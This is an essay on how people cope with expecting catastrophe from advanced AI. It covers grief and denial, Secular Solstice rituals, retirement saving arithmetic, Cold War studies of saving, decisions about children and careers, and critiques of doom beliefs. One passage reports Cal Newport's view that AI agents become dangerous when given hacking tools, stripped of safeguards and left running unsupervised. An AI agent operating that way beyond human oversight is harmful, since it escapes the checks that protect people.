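AI has become more prominent since ChatGPT appeared. *Solstice Then And Now*, a speech written for the Secular Solstice ritual, notes that the ritual now includes more pieces about "making meaning with limited time". At the Bay Area Solstice in December 2022, Clara Collier read from C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on the atomic bomb, in which he hopes the bomb will find people "doing sensible and human things".

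The speech *Dying Outside, Part 2* dates from the same year and ends with the same passage, without Lewis's mention of prayer. It tells the story of Hal Finney, a programmer with ALS, which gradually paralyzes people. By 2013 he was breathing and eating through tubes. He could still write code by moving his eyes, about 50 times more slowly than before, and he described his life as very satisfying. After he died in 2014, a company froze his body in the hope of reviving him. Prediction markets gave that a 6% chance. Secular Solstice's speaker concludes from this story that evidence should change a person's beliefs by the right amount, and that despair changes them by too much. Someone who learns that he has a few years to live still has 24 hours tomorrow to work and play.

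Finney shows that a person can live well without expecting to live long. But he also wrote that he was comfortable with his legacy, which human extinction would have erased. The point about reasoning is a good reply to someone who concludes from the forecast that tomorrow will be worthless, but it helps less when someone's beliefs are accurate and they are sad about them.

In 2025 Arnold made the event darker than usual and told the audience he didn't think humanity would survive. In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025), he explains that he wanted people to grieve in advance, so that a vague fear would have less power over them. He expected fewer than a quarter of them to share his pessimism. Many found the evening moving, and Royster reports that only a small minority told Arnold they felt alienated or annoyed. But one attendee wrote that it had brought back grief and anger they thought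 they had dealt with, and described the result as "depression as a service". Arnold offered a refund to anybody who left feeling worse, and thought it would be a mistake to hold such an event every year.

A ritual can also change what people believe. In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, a Christian who works at an AI safety office and attended one of the Berkeley events complains that speakers treated the danger as common knowledge without arguing for it, which made the belief seem normal. Arnold shares the concern and warns organizers not to use what he calls a "somewhat-hypnotic" evening to shape people's beliefs. Such influence is hard to avoid completely, because a song that comforts people who already expect a catastrophe may also persuade someone who came for the singing.

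### Calm as a way of not looking

Ruby, a LessWrong writer who became a parent in 2024, thinks some of these methods are ways of avoiding the problem. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), he compares his situation to having a terminally ill loved one, except that he and everyone he loves have the illness. He thinks it is appropriate to feel awful about this. In his view, people may legitimately change such feelings by making their beliefs more accurate, improving the world or remembering the good that exists alongside the bad, but not by adopting comforting beliefs or filling their attention with distractions. He argues that someone who believes in the danger but never thinks about it may, in practice, be no better off than someone who doesn't believe in it.

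In a companion post, *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), Ruby applies this to other people's advice. Turner's post feels to him like denial, because Turner goes straight to valor without making room for sorrow. Ruby is also unsure about Johannes Mayer, who reports being at peace while working against a doom he believes he can't prevent. Ruby doesn't want to stop feeling bad about the world until it gets better.

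The objection hardly applies to Duleba, who makes time to look at what she expects to lose. It applies most clearly to Sarah, who admits in *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* that she compartmentalizes. She can only bear to think about AI's pace for minutes or hours at a time. She argues that people should think about it while working on the risk, and spend the rest of their time in a slower world where it's fine to let a day slip by. She accepts that this is a form of denial. Ruby judges it less harshly than she does, and sees nothing wrong with putting feelings aside for a while, as long as the person isn't always trying to avoid them.

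A surgeon who ignores her fear during an operation isn't denying that the patient could die. Someone who is calm about AI can check for denial by asking whether he still reads bad news and knows what would change his mind. If he has stopped opening reports that might raise his estimate of the risk, his calm is probably keeping him uninformed.

Looking can also become a bad habit. One reader told Ruby that his approach sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, as if a person had to keep a high P(doom) in mind as many hours a day as possible. Ruby had already written that he probably looks too much and that it will hurt him a bit. He had also noted that depression makes people's predictions gloomier, so constant attention to the danger could make a forecast less accurate.

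Yudkowsky's earlier essay "Feeling Rational" seems to support Ruby. According to the summary in LessWrong's *Rationality*, it argues that strong emotions can be rational, but shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about events that don't depend on those emotions. In an extract that Scammell and DivineMango reproduce, Yudkowsky writes that when something terrible happens, he doesn't escape his sadness through "fake consolations and false silver linings".

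This doesn't contradict Turner, since a sad person can be rational without a cheerful one being irrational. Nor does it contradict Yudkowsky's 2025 essay, in which he rejects drama but doesn't claim to have switched off suffering. The views conflict only if feelings *ought* to fit the facts, as fear fits a charging bull. Ruby seems to believe something like this, and many people would agree that something was wrong with a father who felt nothing when his daughter died, however well he handled the funeral. Turner's remark about theorems doesn't address this view, because cheerfulness may be useful without being a fitting response to a death.

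Still, sadness can be the right response to the forecast without being the right mood for most of the day. A widow's loss is as real after ten years as after ten days, but people don't expect her to grieve as intensely. Pleasure is also a fitting response to dinner with friends. And someone with a P(doom) of 10% faces a serious danger rather than a death that has already happened, so worry fits better than mourning.

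### What doing one's best can console

A doctor who did everything right and still lost a patient has no reason to feel guilty, but she may grieve. Sabien's standard addresses the guilt but can do much less about the grief. Grief is most of what a frightened parent feels, because the parent is worried about the child, not about whether he himself acted well.

Logan Strohl, who wrote the top comment on Sabien's post, found one version of the idea self-deceptive. Ruby guesses that Strohl objected because someone who changes his victory condition when he can't meet the old one may be pretending he no longer wants the original goal. In a postscript, Sabien says he conceded during the discussion that he was "actually just wrong here" and that people should be "Potential Knights of Infinite Resignation". The phrase comes from Kierkegaard, whose knight gives up all hope of having what he loves most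 but goes on loving it. This attitude is less comforting than changing one's victory condition, but more honest about what has been lost.

Effort can also be a poor goal. *MIRI’s Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* likens replacing survival as the goal to "Trying to Try rather than trying", though it describes this as less harmful than adopting a false belief. A person whose goal is to have tried can stop once the effort looks respectable. They can avoid this by keeping survival as the goal when choosing what to do, and using effort only to judge themselves afterwards. Cicero reports a Stoic comparison with an archer, who does everything he can to shoot straight but doesn't control whether he hits the target. An archer who stopped caring about the target couldn't tell which shot was his best. Sabien's standard therefore requires caring about the outcome, because "best" has no meaning otherwise.

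Sabien believes that Soares does something similar, and in practice they are close, although Soares's statement that "we will be measured only by what actually happens" sounds like the opposite. Soares also sees no point in guilt once a person has learned from a mistake, and he tells people to choose whichever available action seems most likely to lead to a good future. Unlike Sabien, Soares does without a favorable judgment of himself, which may suit people who would otherwise worry about whether their best was good enough.

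Two other writers found relief in their own conduct. *Uncertainty about my impact used to cause tons of anxiety* describes how its writer realized they would keep trying to help others even with basically no hope of success, and then stopped comparing their life with an easier one in which they had given up. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* argues for modesty because preventing a catastrophe will take small contributions from many people. It calls the belief that one person can do it alone delusional, and adds that everyone could still die if the others don't do their part. Psychologists would probably class both as meaning-focused coping, because each writer draws on values and purpose while the threat remains.

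None of this helps people who believe that they didn't do their best. An engineer who spent five years making AI more powerful, against his better judgment, can't truthfully tell himself that he did. He could follow Yudkowsky's example by working out what he did wrong, changing what he does next and refusing to make his remorse the main subject. He could also start applying Sabien's standard today, since it concerns only what a person can do from where he is now.

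## How far to change plans for work, savings and children

People who expect a catastrophe from advanced AI disagree about whether to save for retirement. *Mourning a life without AI* argues that buying property, getting a long education and investing for retirement make much less sense if superintelligence arrives within ten years. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the danger to the threat of nuclear war, and thinks that a small but real risk of that kind is generally no reason for radical change.

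The first list also includes another pair of winter boots, which doesn't belong there. Boots wear out in a few years, so they are worth buying even for someone who has only ten years left. A short time horizon is a reason against a decision only if much of the benefit would come after that horizon.

### When to use up health and savings

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, noticed that people were putting parts of their normal lives on hold because AI risk was an "emergency". *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (Salamon, 2022) sets out two principles for deciding when this makes sense.

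People can get more done now by skipping sleep, giving up exercise, calling in favors or running up credit card debt, but this leaves them worse off later. Staying up may make sense for someone with five hours to solve a problem, but someone with a year will get more done by going to bed.

The other concerns how well people know what to do. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage can sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because she knows what the money will achieve. When nobody knows what will help, people do better to keep broadly useful things such as health, curiosity and friendships, since these are more likely to help than whatever they would trade them for.

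Salamon thinks AI risk is a poorly understood emergency. In 2022 she would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period was a couple of years away, or more than thirty. She suspects that many people who are burning themselves out on one approach would contribute at least as much, even over five years, by building broader skills. This conclusion depends more on how poorly the risk is understood than on when the danger will come.

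The near end of her range has already passed, but the ignorance remains. Hubinger admitted in September 2026 that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is good evidence of that. Her argument is weaker for people with a definite task and a deadline. A campaigner whose bill comes to a vote next month can reasonably lose some sleep over it, as long as she doesn't expect every month to be like that.

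Salamon also describes a healthier change that can look similar. Some people who nearly die stop doing things they never cared about, and fear of AI might likewise prompt someone to make friends now or try more original research. She tells the two apart by their effect on long-term abilities. Someone making the healthier change still exercises and takes an interest in new things, while someone exhausting himself lives on stimulants and has no time to read a textbook. One reader realized that emergencies appealed to them because "all the moves are forced moves", which spared them difficult choices.

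### The case for changing very little

*Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much*, by the writer Justis, starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century. Justis respects Ord but distrusts broad forecasts because history is full of surprises. For example, a world war could slow AI research, or a breakthrough in another field could draw attention away from it. Justis therefore divides the estimate by five to get 2%.

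For comparison, the post puts an American's lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1%, of an opioid overdose at 1.5% and of cancer at 14%. Few parents would decide against having a child because the child could die of an overdose. Justis recommends wearing a seatbelt, being nice to AI safety researchers and putting a little money in a retirement account.

One reader pointed out that the post mainly argues that the risk is low, although its title had led them to expect reasons why even a high risk shouldn't change a life plan. Scammell and DivineMango similarly estimate that the argument works only if the chance of near-term doom is below about 0.4. Dividing by five would make almost any forecast look manageable, since 50% becomes 10% and even 95% becomes 19%. Some surprises would also upset the status quo, such as the nuclear war on Justis's own list, which would ruin most life plans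 by itself.

The comparison with cancer is also misleading, because cancer mostly kills people late in life, after they have raised their children and spent some of their pensions. A 2% risk spread over 80 years is about one in 4,000 a year. Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade is at least 40 times as high per year, and several times a healthy thirty-year-old's ordinary risk of dying in that decade. The post is persuasive for readers who accept its 2%, but it contains no advice for those who don't.

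### The pension story

The anecdote that people cite for the opposite approach is weaker than its title suggests. In *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, Tobes (2024) recalls an alignment researcher saying at a London party in 2022 that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they doubted they would need it. Tobes was relaying one person's remark about an organization other than Tobes's own, from a memory the post describes as "so so". The staff also apparently still took the minimum pension.

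Several people who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum said they still paid into their pensions. One suggested that people who work on reducing catastrophic risks think of their savings as "a performance bonus". But after a week in February 2024 when Google announced Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI showed its video generator, Sora, another regretted every contribution. This person's central forecast had hardly changed, but the longest timelines now seemed less likely. Those timelines matter to the decision because a pension pays off mainly if AI takes a long time or turns out well, but one week of announcements is weak evidence about the next thirty years.

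### The arithmetic of saving

Suppose a person puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 50%, with the danger constant throughout. The yearly hazard, *h*, is then the rate that leaves a 50% chance of getting through the decade:

e^(−10*h*) = 0.5, so *h* = ln 2 / 10 ≈ 0.069, or about 6.9% a year

A dollar that grows by 4% a year after inflation becomes about $3.24 in thirty years (1.04³⁰). Its expected payout is $3.24 multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens first, assuming the money is worthless if one does. If the danger ends after year ten, perhaps because researchers solve alignment, that chance is 50% and the expected payout is $1.62. If the same hazard continues for all thirty years, the chance is 12.5% (0.5³) and the expected payout is about $0.41.

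| Chance of catastrophe within ten years | Yearly hazard | Expected payout if the danger then ends | Expected payout if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $3.24 | $3.24 |
| 10% | 1.1% | $2.92 | $2.36 |
| 50% | 6.9% | $1.62 | $0.41 |
| 95% | 30% | $0.16 | $0.0004 |

The expected return on savings depends heavily on whether the danger continues after the first decade. If the chance of catastrophe in that decade is 50%, a saver who thinks the danger will then pass still expects to get back more than she put in, while one who thinks it will never let up expects to lose most of her money. Growth of 4% a year offsets a continuing hazard of about 3.9% a year, or a 32% chance of catastrophe per decade. Above that level, waiting longer lowers the expected payout.

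At an event on AI policy that Tobes organized in June 2023, guests placed notes on a graph to show their views. The largest group put the chance of catastrophe at around 25% in about 20 years, and the next largest at around 75% in about seven. If the risk continued at those rates, a dollar saved for thirty years would have an expected payout of about $2.11 for the first group and less than one cent for the second. The two groups therefore had good reason to make quite different financial plans.

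### What the expected payout leaves out

A dollar is worth more to someone who has little money. A person who saves nothing and then reaches seventy may be desperate for money, so savings can be worth having even when their expected payout is low.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Someone divides a fixed sum between spending now and spending in retirement, with no other income in old age. She saves a share *s*, each saved dollar grows to *R* dollars, and *p* is her chance of reaching retirement. If her wellbeing in each period is the logarithm of what she spends, she should choose *s* to maximize

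ln(1 − *s*) + *p* ln(*Rs*)

which gives *s* = *p*/(1 + *p*). If she is sure to reach retirement, she saves half. If *p* is 50%, she saves a third. Halving her chance of needing the money therefore cuts her saving by only a third. If the 6.9% hazard continues for thirty years, *p* is 12.5% and she saves 11%. A state pension would reduce these shares, because she could then survive in old age with little of her own.

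Her best choice doesn't depend on *R*. A higher return makes each saved dollar worth more, but it also makes her richer in old age, when an extra dollar would then matter less to her. With logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel exactly. Rapid growth from AI would therefore not change her plan if its only effect were to raise the return on her savings.

Elon Musk said on a podcast in January 2026 that people shouldn't save for a retirement 10 or 20 years away, because AI and robots will end scarcity (Fortune, 2026). The columnist Allison Schrager replies that nobody knows what will happen, and that people save to protect themselves against this uncertainty. Musk's advice could be disastrous if AI makes the owners of companies rich but leaves everyone else without wages, since savings would then be more valuable than ever. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* reports that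 some people favor saving more because they think share prices don't yet reflect how soon powerful AI will arrive. But they are betting that other investors have overlooked a very widely discussed subject.

It is also easy to underestimate how much it costs to stop saving if the catastrophe never comes. Suppose a worker plans to save the same amount every year for thirty years, but skips the first ten because she expects a catastrophe. At 4% growth, those ten payments would have produced 47% of her final savings. To catch up, she would have to save almost twice as much in each of the remaining twenty years. If she saves and the catastrophe does come, she loses much less, because she has only lived a little more cheaply for a while.

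*You will be OK* suggests that if a person can't control a probability X of doom, she should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. This is like the card player ignoring the cards that can't save her, but it goes slightly too far for money. People live through the years before a catastrophe, and a holiday in those years is worth having whatever follows. In the model above, someone who planned only for survival would save half her money, when a third would be better.

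Saving for retirement doesn't always lock money away. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), Jeff Kaufman argues that Americans with short timelines often avoid retirement accounts because they wrongly believe they can't get the money out. Savers can withdraw contributions to one common type, a Roth 401(k), without tax or penalty by first moving them into another account, though some employers allow this only when a worker leaves. The law also protects retirement accounts in bankruptcy, and an employer may match contributions. If an employer matched every dollar, the $0.41 in the table would become about $0.81. Kaufman's advice doesn't apply in Britain, where people generally can't withdraw money from a private pension until their mid-fifties.

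### Whether frightened people save less

Critics sometimes treat saving as a test of sincerity. According to *You can't really bet on doom*, the psychologist Paul Bloom suspected that a man with gloomy views on AI had avoided questions about his retirement savings because his beliefs had no effect on how he lived. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have made similar challenges. But saving is a poor test of most believers, because a moderate risk barely changes how much they should save. In the simple model, someone who expects a 10% risk that ends after a decade should save 47% of her money, compared with 50% if there were no risk, and an observer wouldn't notice the difference. The challenge is fair to someone who claims to be nearly certain of catastrophe and still makes large voluntary contributions to a pension she can't withdraw from early.

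The best evidence on what frightened people do comes from the Cold War. The economist Joel Slemrod reasoned that people who expect a nuclear war have less reason to save. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added measures of the nuclear threat to a standard statistical model of postwar American saving, and the results suggested that greater fear went with less saving. But much else changed in those decades that could also have affected saving. One of his measures was the Doomsday Clock, which shows how worried a group of experts is and may not follow the public's mood.

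A second study, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990), compared nineteen wealthy countries between 1981 and 1984. Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percent higher, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, after allowing for other influences on saving.

This effect is too large to take at face value. If the 10 percent means a tenth of the population, and those people stopped saving, the savings rate of a country that saved 10 percent of its income would fall by only about one point. For the rate to fall by four points, those people would have to spend far more than they earned, or everyone else would have to become more fearful too. Nineteen countries is also a very small sample for separating the effect of fear from differences in pensions, taxes and culture.

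The third study is better because it compares individuals. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money, even after the analysis accounted for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. But fear may not have been the cause. Someone in financial trouble may save less and also become gloomier about everything, and the analysis could adjust only for differences that the surveys measured.

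Russett and Slemrod also report that the share of Americans who saw at least a 50% chance of world war within ten years fell from 52% in 1983 to 29% in 1989. If the cross-country estimate applied, the American saving rate should have risen by around nine percentage points, but it drifted down. Fear of war probably affected saving, but much less than the estimate implies.

Recent research on AI and saving is about job loss. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses a nationally representative American survey from December 2024 and December 2025. After adjusting for income, age and other factors, workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the coming year. Economists would usually predict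 the opposite, because people who expect to lose income have a reason to save more.

These workers may simply have expected to have less money. In 2025, 35% of workers who could no longer afford the same goods expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who still could. *Threats of AI?*, by Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, studies actual contributions to voluntary pensions in Luxembourg, but it too is about threats to work. No published study appears to have compared the savings of people with high and low P(doom), though a survey could do so with only a few extra questions.

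### Having children

Julia Wise expects AI to transform the world soon, though she admits she may be entirely wrong. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, she discusses whether having children is fair to them. In the 1980s, a friend's parents had a similar worry about nuclear war and asked their priest whether they could still have a child. He said yes. Wise thinks a reasonably happy life cut short is better than no life at all. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

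A commenter on *Mourning a life without AI* disagrees, arguing that any child may die young, but nobody sets out to have a child they *know* will die of cancer at ten. The commenter imagines the child learning that its parents never expected it to drive a car or have a first kiss, and thinks this would feel like a cruel joke.

The disagreement is partly about probability. A parent who puts the risk at 10% over the next decade expects a child born now to reach age ten and probably adulthood. The commenter's comparison fits a parent who is close to certain of doom. Even then, Wise could reply that ten happy years are worth having. Her children's answer is touching but can't settle the question, because we can only ask people who were born. If Wise is right, having a child is not unfair to the child, but a couple who decide against it have not wronged anybody either.

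Another parent made the historical comparison in *How can I look at my children and not already be mourning their death from day 1?*, pointing out that people had children when fewer than half survived to adulthood. Someone replied that if each of four children independently had a 50% chance of dying of smallpox, their parents had a one in 16 chance of losing them all, whereas with a 50% chance of extinction from AI, the chance of losing all four is 50%. Two children survive on average in both cases, but earlier parents could usually expect some of their family to carry on.

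Salamon is "actively not excited" about people who give up on romance or children because they think AI risk demands it. She worries that a person who sets aside their deepest goals also loses some of their ability to care about anything else. She calls this the hardest of her opinions to justify, and she bases it mostly on her own experience and on watching other people. Fertility also declines with age, so a woman of 35 who puts off the decision for ten years to see whether the forecast was right may no longer be able to have children.

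There seem to be no reliable figures on how many people decide not to have children because of AI. Surveys have more often covered climate change. Justis fears that the same apocalyptic mood is spreading to AI.

### Choosing studies and work

In 2021 Tobes met a machine learning student who felt lonely and "a bit crazy" because his lab colleagues treated his fears about AI as science fiction. A year later the student had left his PhD and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him. His forecast hadn't changed, so something else must have made him feel better, perhaps leaving those colleagues. The end of the pandemic lockdowns may also have helped, since Tobes had suspected at the time that isolation was part of the problem.

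The case for abandoning a long course of study is often weaker than it sounds. If there is a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years and the hazard is constant, a student starting a five-year degree has a 71% chance of finishing it before a catastrophe. The five years are worth something even without the career if she enjoys the work, but the forecast gives her a better reason to leave if she is only enduring it for a job she would start at thirty-five. *How would how I want to spend my life change* similarly concludes that a high chance of extinction before 2030 makes it unwise to accept "pain now" for vague future benefits.

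The same piece argues that someone who expects extinction that soon should care less about curing cancer and more about reducing the risk, but it warns against dropping everything. A person with no realistic route into AI safety may do more good by donating. This advice is sensible because the field already turns away applicants like Ezra in Ivanov's sketches. A nurse who retrains for an AI safety job gives up useful work now for a modest chance of contributing later.

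Few people seem to follow either extreme. CyrilB (2025) asked forum readers in *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* whether they lived as if they might die soon, and one asked in reply what that would even look like. One answer, from a contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, is to keep saving for retirement but spend more freely, throw more parties, donate only to reducing existential risk and move into a career in AI.

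### Plans that work either way

A plan is robust if it turns out reasonably well whether or not the catastrophe comes. To check a plan, a person can imagine both futures in 2040 and ask how much they would regret the choice in each. Seeing friends more often turns out well in both. Working eighty hours a week until one's health fails turns out badly if the catastrophe never comes, and does little good if it does, unless the work happened to matter.

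Many of the abilities that Salamon wants people to build pass this test, including honesty, scientific knowledge and experience of finishing projects in groups. Some cheap precautions pass it too. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* recommends using a password manager, storing some food and water, and agreeing with relatives to confirm any urgent request for money through a second channel. These would not stop a superintelligence, but they would help with fraud, cyberattacks and power cuts, which are much more likely.

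A robust plan does less well in each possible future than a plan made for that future alone. Someone who keeps up a pension and also cuts her hours to see more of her family will have less money at seventy than a colleague who ignored the forecast, and fewer good memories in 2035 than one who spent everything. At a P(doom) of 10% or 50%, this is a small sacrifice for being prepared either way. At 95%, she is giving up a good deal to prepare for the one future in twenty where she grows old, and she could reasonably limit her pension contributions to what her employer will match.

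She can revise that decision every year. She can also take leave from a degree before quitting it, or try a three-month fellowship before changing careers. She can't try out having a child in this way, and calling that choice robust depends on accepting Wise's view that a short, happy life is good for the person who lives it.

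## The view that the belief itself should be questioned

Some critics think a person who can't sleep because of AI should re-examine why she expects a catastrophe before she looks for ways to cope with it. Some of them think the forecast is wrong or has too little evidence behind it. Others think a close-knit group produces the belief and rewards people for holding it. Still others argue that constant alarm keeps itself going, even if the forecast is right. People often treat these arguments as one, but a person can accept any of them and reject the others.

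### Whether the forecast has enough support

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball blames the AI industry for the story that AI could cause human extinction. Writing a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation, he complains that journalists hardly asked how people at AI companies could know the odds of extinction, and assumed that whoever builds a technology understands it best. Ball thinks the companies have exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and the public's inexperience in questioning technologists, and that they now believe their own myth of genius. He objects more to how the industry frames the question than to any particular estimate of the odds.

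Ball is right that knowing how to train a language model doesn't qualify anyone to predict what it will do to the world. But most of his argument is about how the warning spread, not whether it is true.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport explains that the systems that worry people are agents, which are ordinary computer programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and carry it out. He thinks agents become dangerous when developers give them hacking tools, remove the model's safeguards, and leave them running for days with few checks and no supervision. By contrast, OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records from coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. Newport thinks companies could stop developing the dangerous kind and lose almost no revenue, and he suspects they continue because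 of a quasi-religious hope that superintelligence will save the world.

Newport expects these agents to do serious harm, but doesn't believe they can become superintelligent on their own, because language models have uneven and limited abilities. This is the claim that matters most to someone afraid of extinction, but he offers little support for it. Abilities that were limited in September 2026 may not stay limited, and developers could combine language models with something else. His advice, to stop building the most dangerous systems, is fairly close to what many believers want.

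Another complaint, which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, is that the AI safety community has no standard argument for its forecast and no single text for a critic to answer. The three work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the question. *Varieties of doom* similarly observes that people who stop believing in one route to catastrophe tend to shift their anxiety to another, so discussion rarely changes their minds.

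Moving from one scenario to another can protect a belief from evidence, but it can also be reasonable, because a disaster may have several possible causes. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks many people mistakenly dismiss the whole danger because they find a rogue AI implausible. He is more worried that superintelligence would confer great power and make dangerous technologies much easier to create. A believer can guard against fooling herself by writing down in advance what would lower her estimate of the risk, and by how much.

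### Belief as the product of a group

*Against doom and pause AI*, segyges's reading list of critics, says in its entry for 1a3orn that people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is compelling than because any particular argument convinced them. This can happen without anybody lying. One LessWrong reader described friends who proclaimed the end of the world whenever a new model came out, and who tried to outdo each other in worry because being more worried suggested being smarter. The reader said that anyone who read about such a group in a book would dismiss it as another doomsday cult.

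*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes an AI safety researcher who became fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. Whenever he mentioned this, people asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the last 1%. The post accepts that 1% of something huge is still huge, but argues that people should notice when their top priority has become perhaps a hundred times less important. Few people are 99% sure of anything about AI, so almost nobody could meet the standard that the question sets.

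Some believers suspect the same thing of themselves. One wrote in a forum discussion that part of them feared it was all "a form of group mental illness", in which people with sad childhoods and a distrust of the powerful kept reinforcing each other's gloomy predictions. But the calmer and more grounded they felt, the more convincing the concern seemed, and they called acknowledging the risk "the healthiest thing that I do". This is some evidence against their suspicion, because a belief sustained only by panic should weaken as the person becomes calmer.

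Critics also argue that deference to Yudkowsky has harmed people's mental health, because readers who accept near-certain doom on his authority are living with a terrifying belief they never checked. A long essay on the Effective Altruism Forum tries to undermine that authority by arguing that he has been confidently wrong about animal consciousness, decision theory, and a well-known argument in the philosophy of mind. It advises readers to be very skeptical of his views. A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky is far too confident, including about AI, but thought the essay exaggerated how basic some of his mistakes were.

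Yudkowsky's mistakes about pigs' consciousness don't show that AI is safe, but they are a good reason not to adopt a 95% estimate of catastrophe just because he holds it. The evidence that such beliefs harm people is weaker. One LessWrong reader recalled major clinical distress that centered on the community's ideas. The reader denied that the community had caused it, but thought some of its ideas could trigger a breakdown in someone already in agony. Nobody seems to have studied how often this happens, or whether people who defer to Yudkowsky fare worse than those who reached a similar estimate by themselves.

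### "Here's the exit"

In late 2022 Valentine, formerly of the Center for Applied Rationality, published the LessWrong post "Here's the exit". He repeatedly says he isn't denying the risk from AI. He is writing for people who want to stop being terrified of it, as he did in 2015 and 2016. Back then everything felt epic, and even the way the center's workshops dealt with garbage seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. At other times he collapsed into despair, and he had a brush with severe depression and suicide.

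Valentine compares the cycle to alcoholism. A person has some inner pain they can't bear to feel, and thinking intensely about the end of the world covers it up. The thinking doesn't remove the pain, so they have to keep doing it until it becomes a habit. Their fear then alarms other people, who get caught in the same cycle. The arguments about AI could all be correct and still be used to cover up pain.

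Valentine uses the body's emergency response as a test. This response, with its racing heart and quick breathing, evolved for dangers that require action within minutes. If it switches on while someone is reading about AI at a desk, Valentine thinks they aren't perceiving their situation accurately. His remedy is to pause when thoughts about AI come up, notice for a few seconds what the body feels, and then carry on. He expects this to be slow and compares the discomfort to withdrawal.

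One reader tried to refute the test with a puzzle. A prisoner will die of thirst in a few days unless he opens a lock with a five-digit code. At one second per attempt, trying all 100,000 codes takes nearly 28 hours, so his life doesn't depend on the next few minutes, but he has good reason to hurry. Another reader replied that the prisoner needs to work steadily, and a pounding heart won't help him do that. The reply supports the test as advice about panic, but it doesn't justify Valentine's stronger statement that frightened people are "hallucinating", since the prisoner sees his danger accurately.

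Valentine also claims that people who try to help before they are "sober" make things worse. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that people have probably done almost all the important work in history while still partly driven by fear. He worried that "deal with your trauma first" could become as paralyzing as "save the world first". Valentine answered that people need to heal only this particular pattern first, not everything, but he still saw basically no point in their working on AI risk until they had it under control. One reader proposed having two groups work on the same research problem, one alarmed and the other calm, to see which made more progress, but nobody appears to have tried it.

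The post leaves readers no obvious way to disagree, a weakness critics also find in forecasts of doom. If a reader says her fear is about AI, Valentine takes this as the addiction distracting her from its real cause. One reader complained that the same argument would work against anybody who cares about anything, including baseball fans. Several people replied that they had never felt anything like what he described but still thought AI would probably wipe out humanity. Others recognized themselves at once. One said the advice would have been tremendously good for them, but still thought AI might kill everyone.

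Those replies suggest that Valentine described some believers accurately but was wrong to generalize to all of them. They also show that people can stop feeling alarmed without changing their forecast. A person who recognizes the pattern can therefore follow his advice without first settling any question about AI.

### An existential mood

Émile Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, looks for the source of such feelings in a whole culture, not just one community. The title repeats what a friend, a political scientist, said in about 2017 when Torres asked how he was. Torres uses "existential mood" to mean a public mood that arises from the answers people take for granted to questions about extinction. They cover whether extinction is possible, how probable it is, whether the probability is rising, whether it could happen soon, whether it is inevitable in the long run, what could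 cause it, and whether we have discovered all the possible causes.

According to Torres, nearly everyone in the West once assumed that humanity was indestructible. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes thought all humans would disappear, but only until the next cycle of the world brought them back. Christianity later made even a temporary disappearance almost unthinkable. People began to take permanent extinction seriously in the 19th century, as religious belief declined. In the early 1850s, physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics and realized that the Earth would someday become uninhabitable. The resulting sense of doom reached the public through books such as H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*.

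This adds to the charge that the belief is a product of the group, because people outside the group can pick it up too. A person who has never visited LessWrong can absorb the assumption that extinction is near from newspapers and friends, and feel a background sadness without ever having considered an argument for it. Torres's questions are also useful as a checklist. Someone who writes down her answer to each, and her reason for it, may find that she has good reasons for thinking extinction is possible but believes it will come soon only because people around her seem to assume so.

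The history is also a reason not to dismiss a mood just because many people share it. The Victorians' gloom spread through poems, novels and conversation, much as fear of AI does now, but the physicists were right that the Earth will not stay habitable forever. The Victorians were wrong to treat this as relevant to daily life, since the end was many millions of years away.

### What the origin of a belief can show

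Learning why somebody holds a belief doesn't reveal whether it is true, and neither does learning that it makes them miserable. But group pressure can change how much evidence a person really has. Suppose a woman starts with an estimate of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks that a thoughtful friend is twice as likely to expect a catastrophe if one is really coming. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × 2ⁿ

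where *n* is the number of friends who reached the belief independently. One such friend raises her estimate to 2 in 21, or about 9.5%. Ten raise the odds to 1,024 to 19, which is about 98%.

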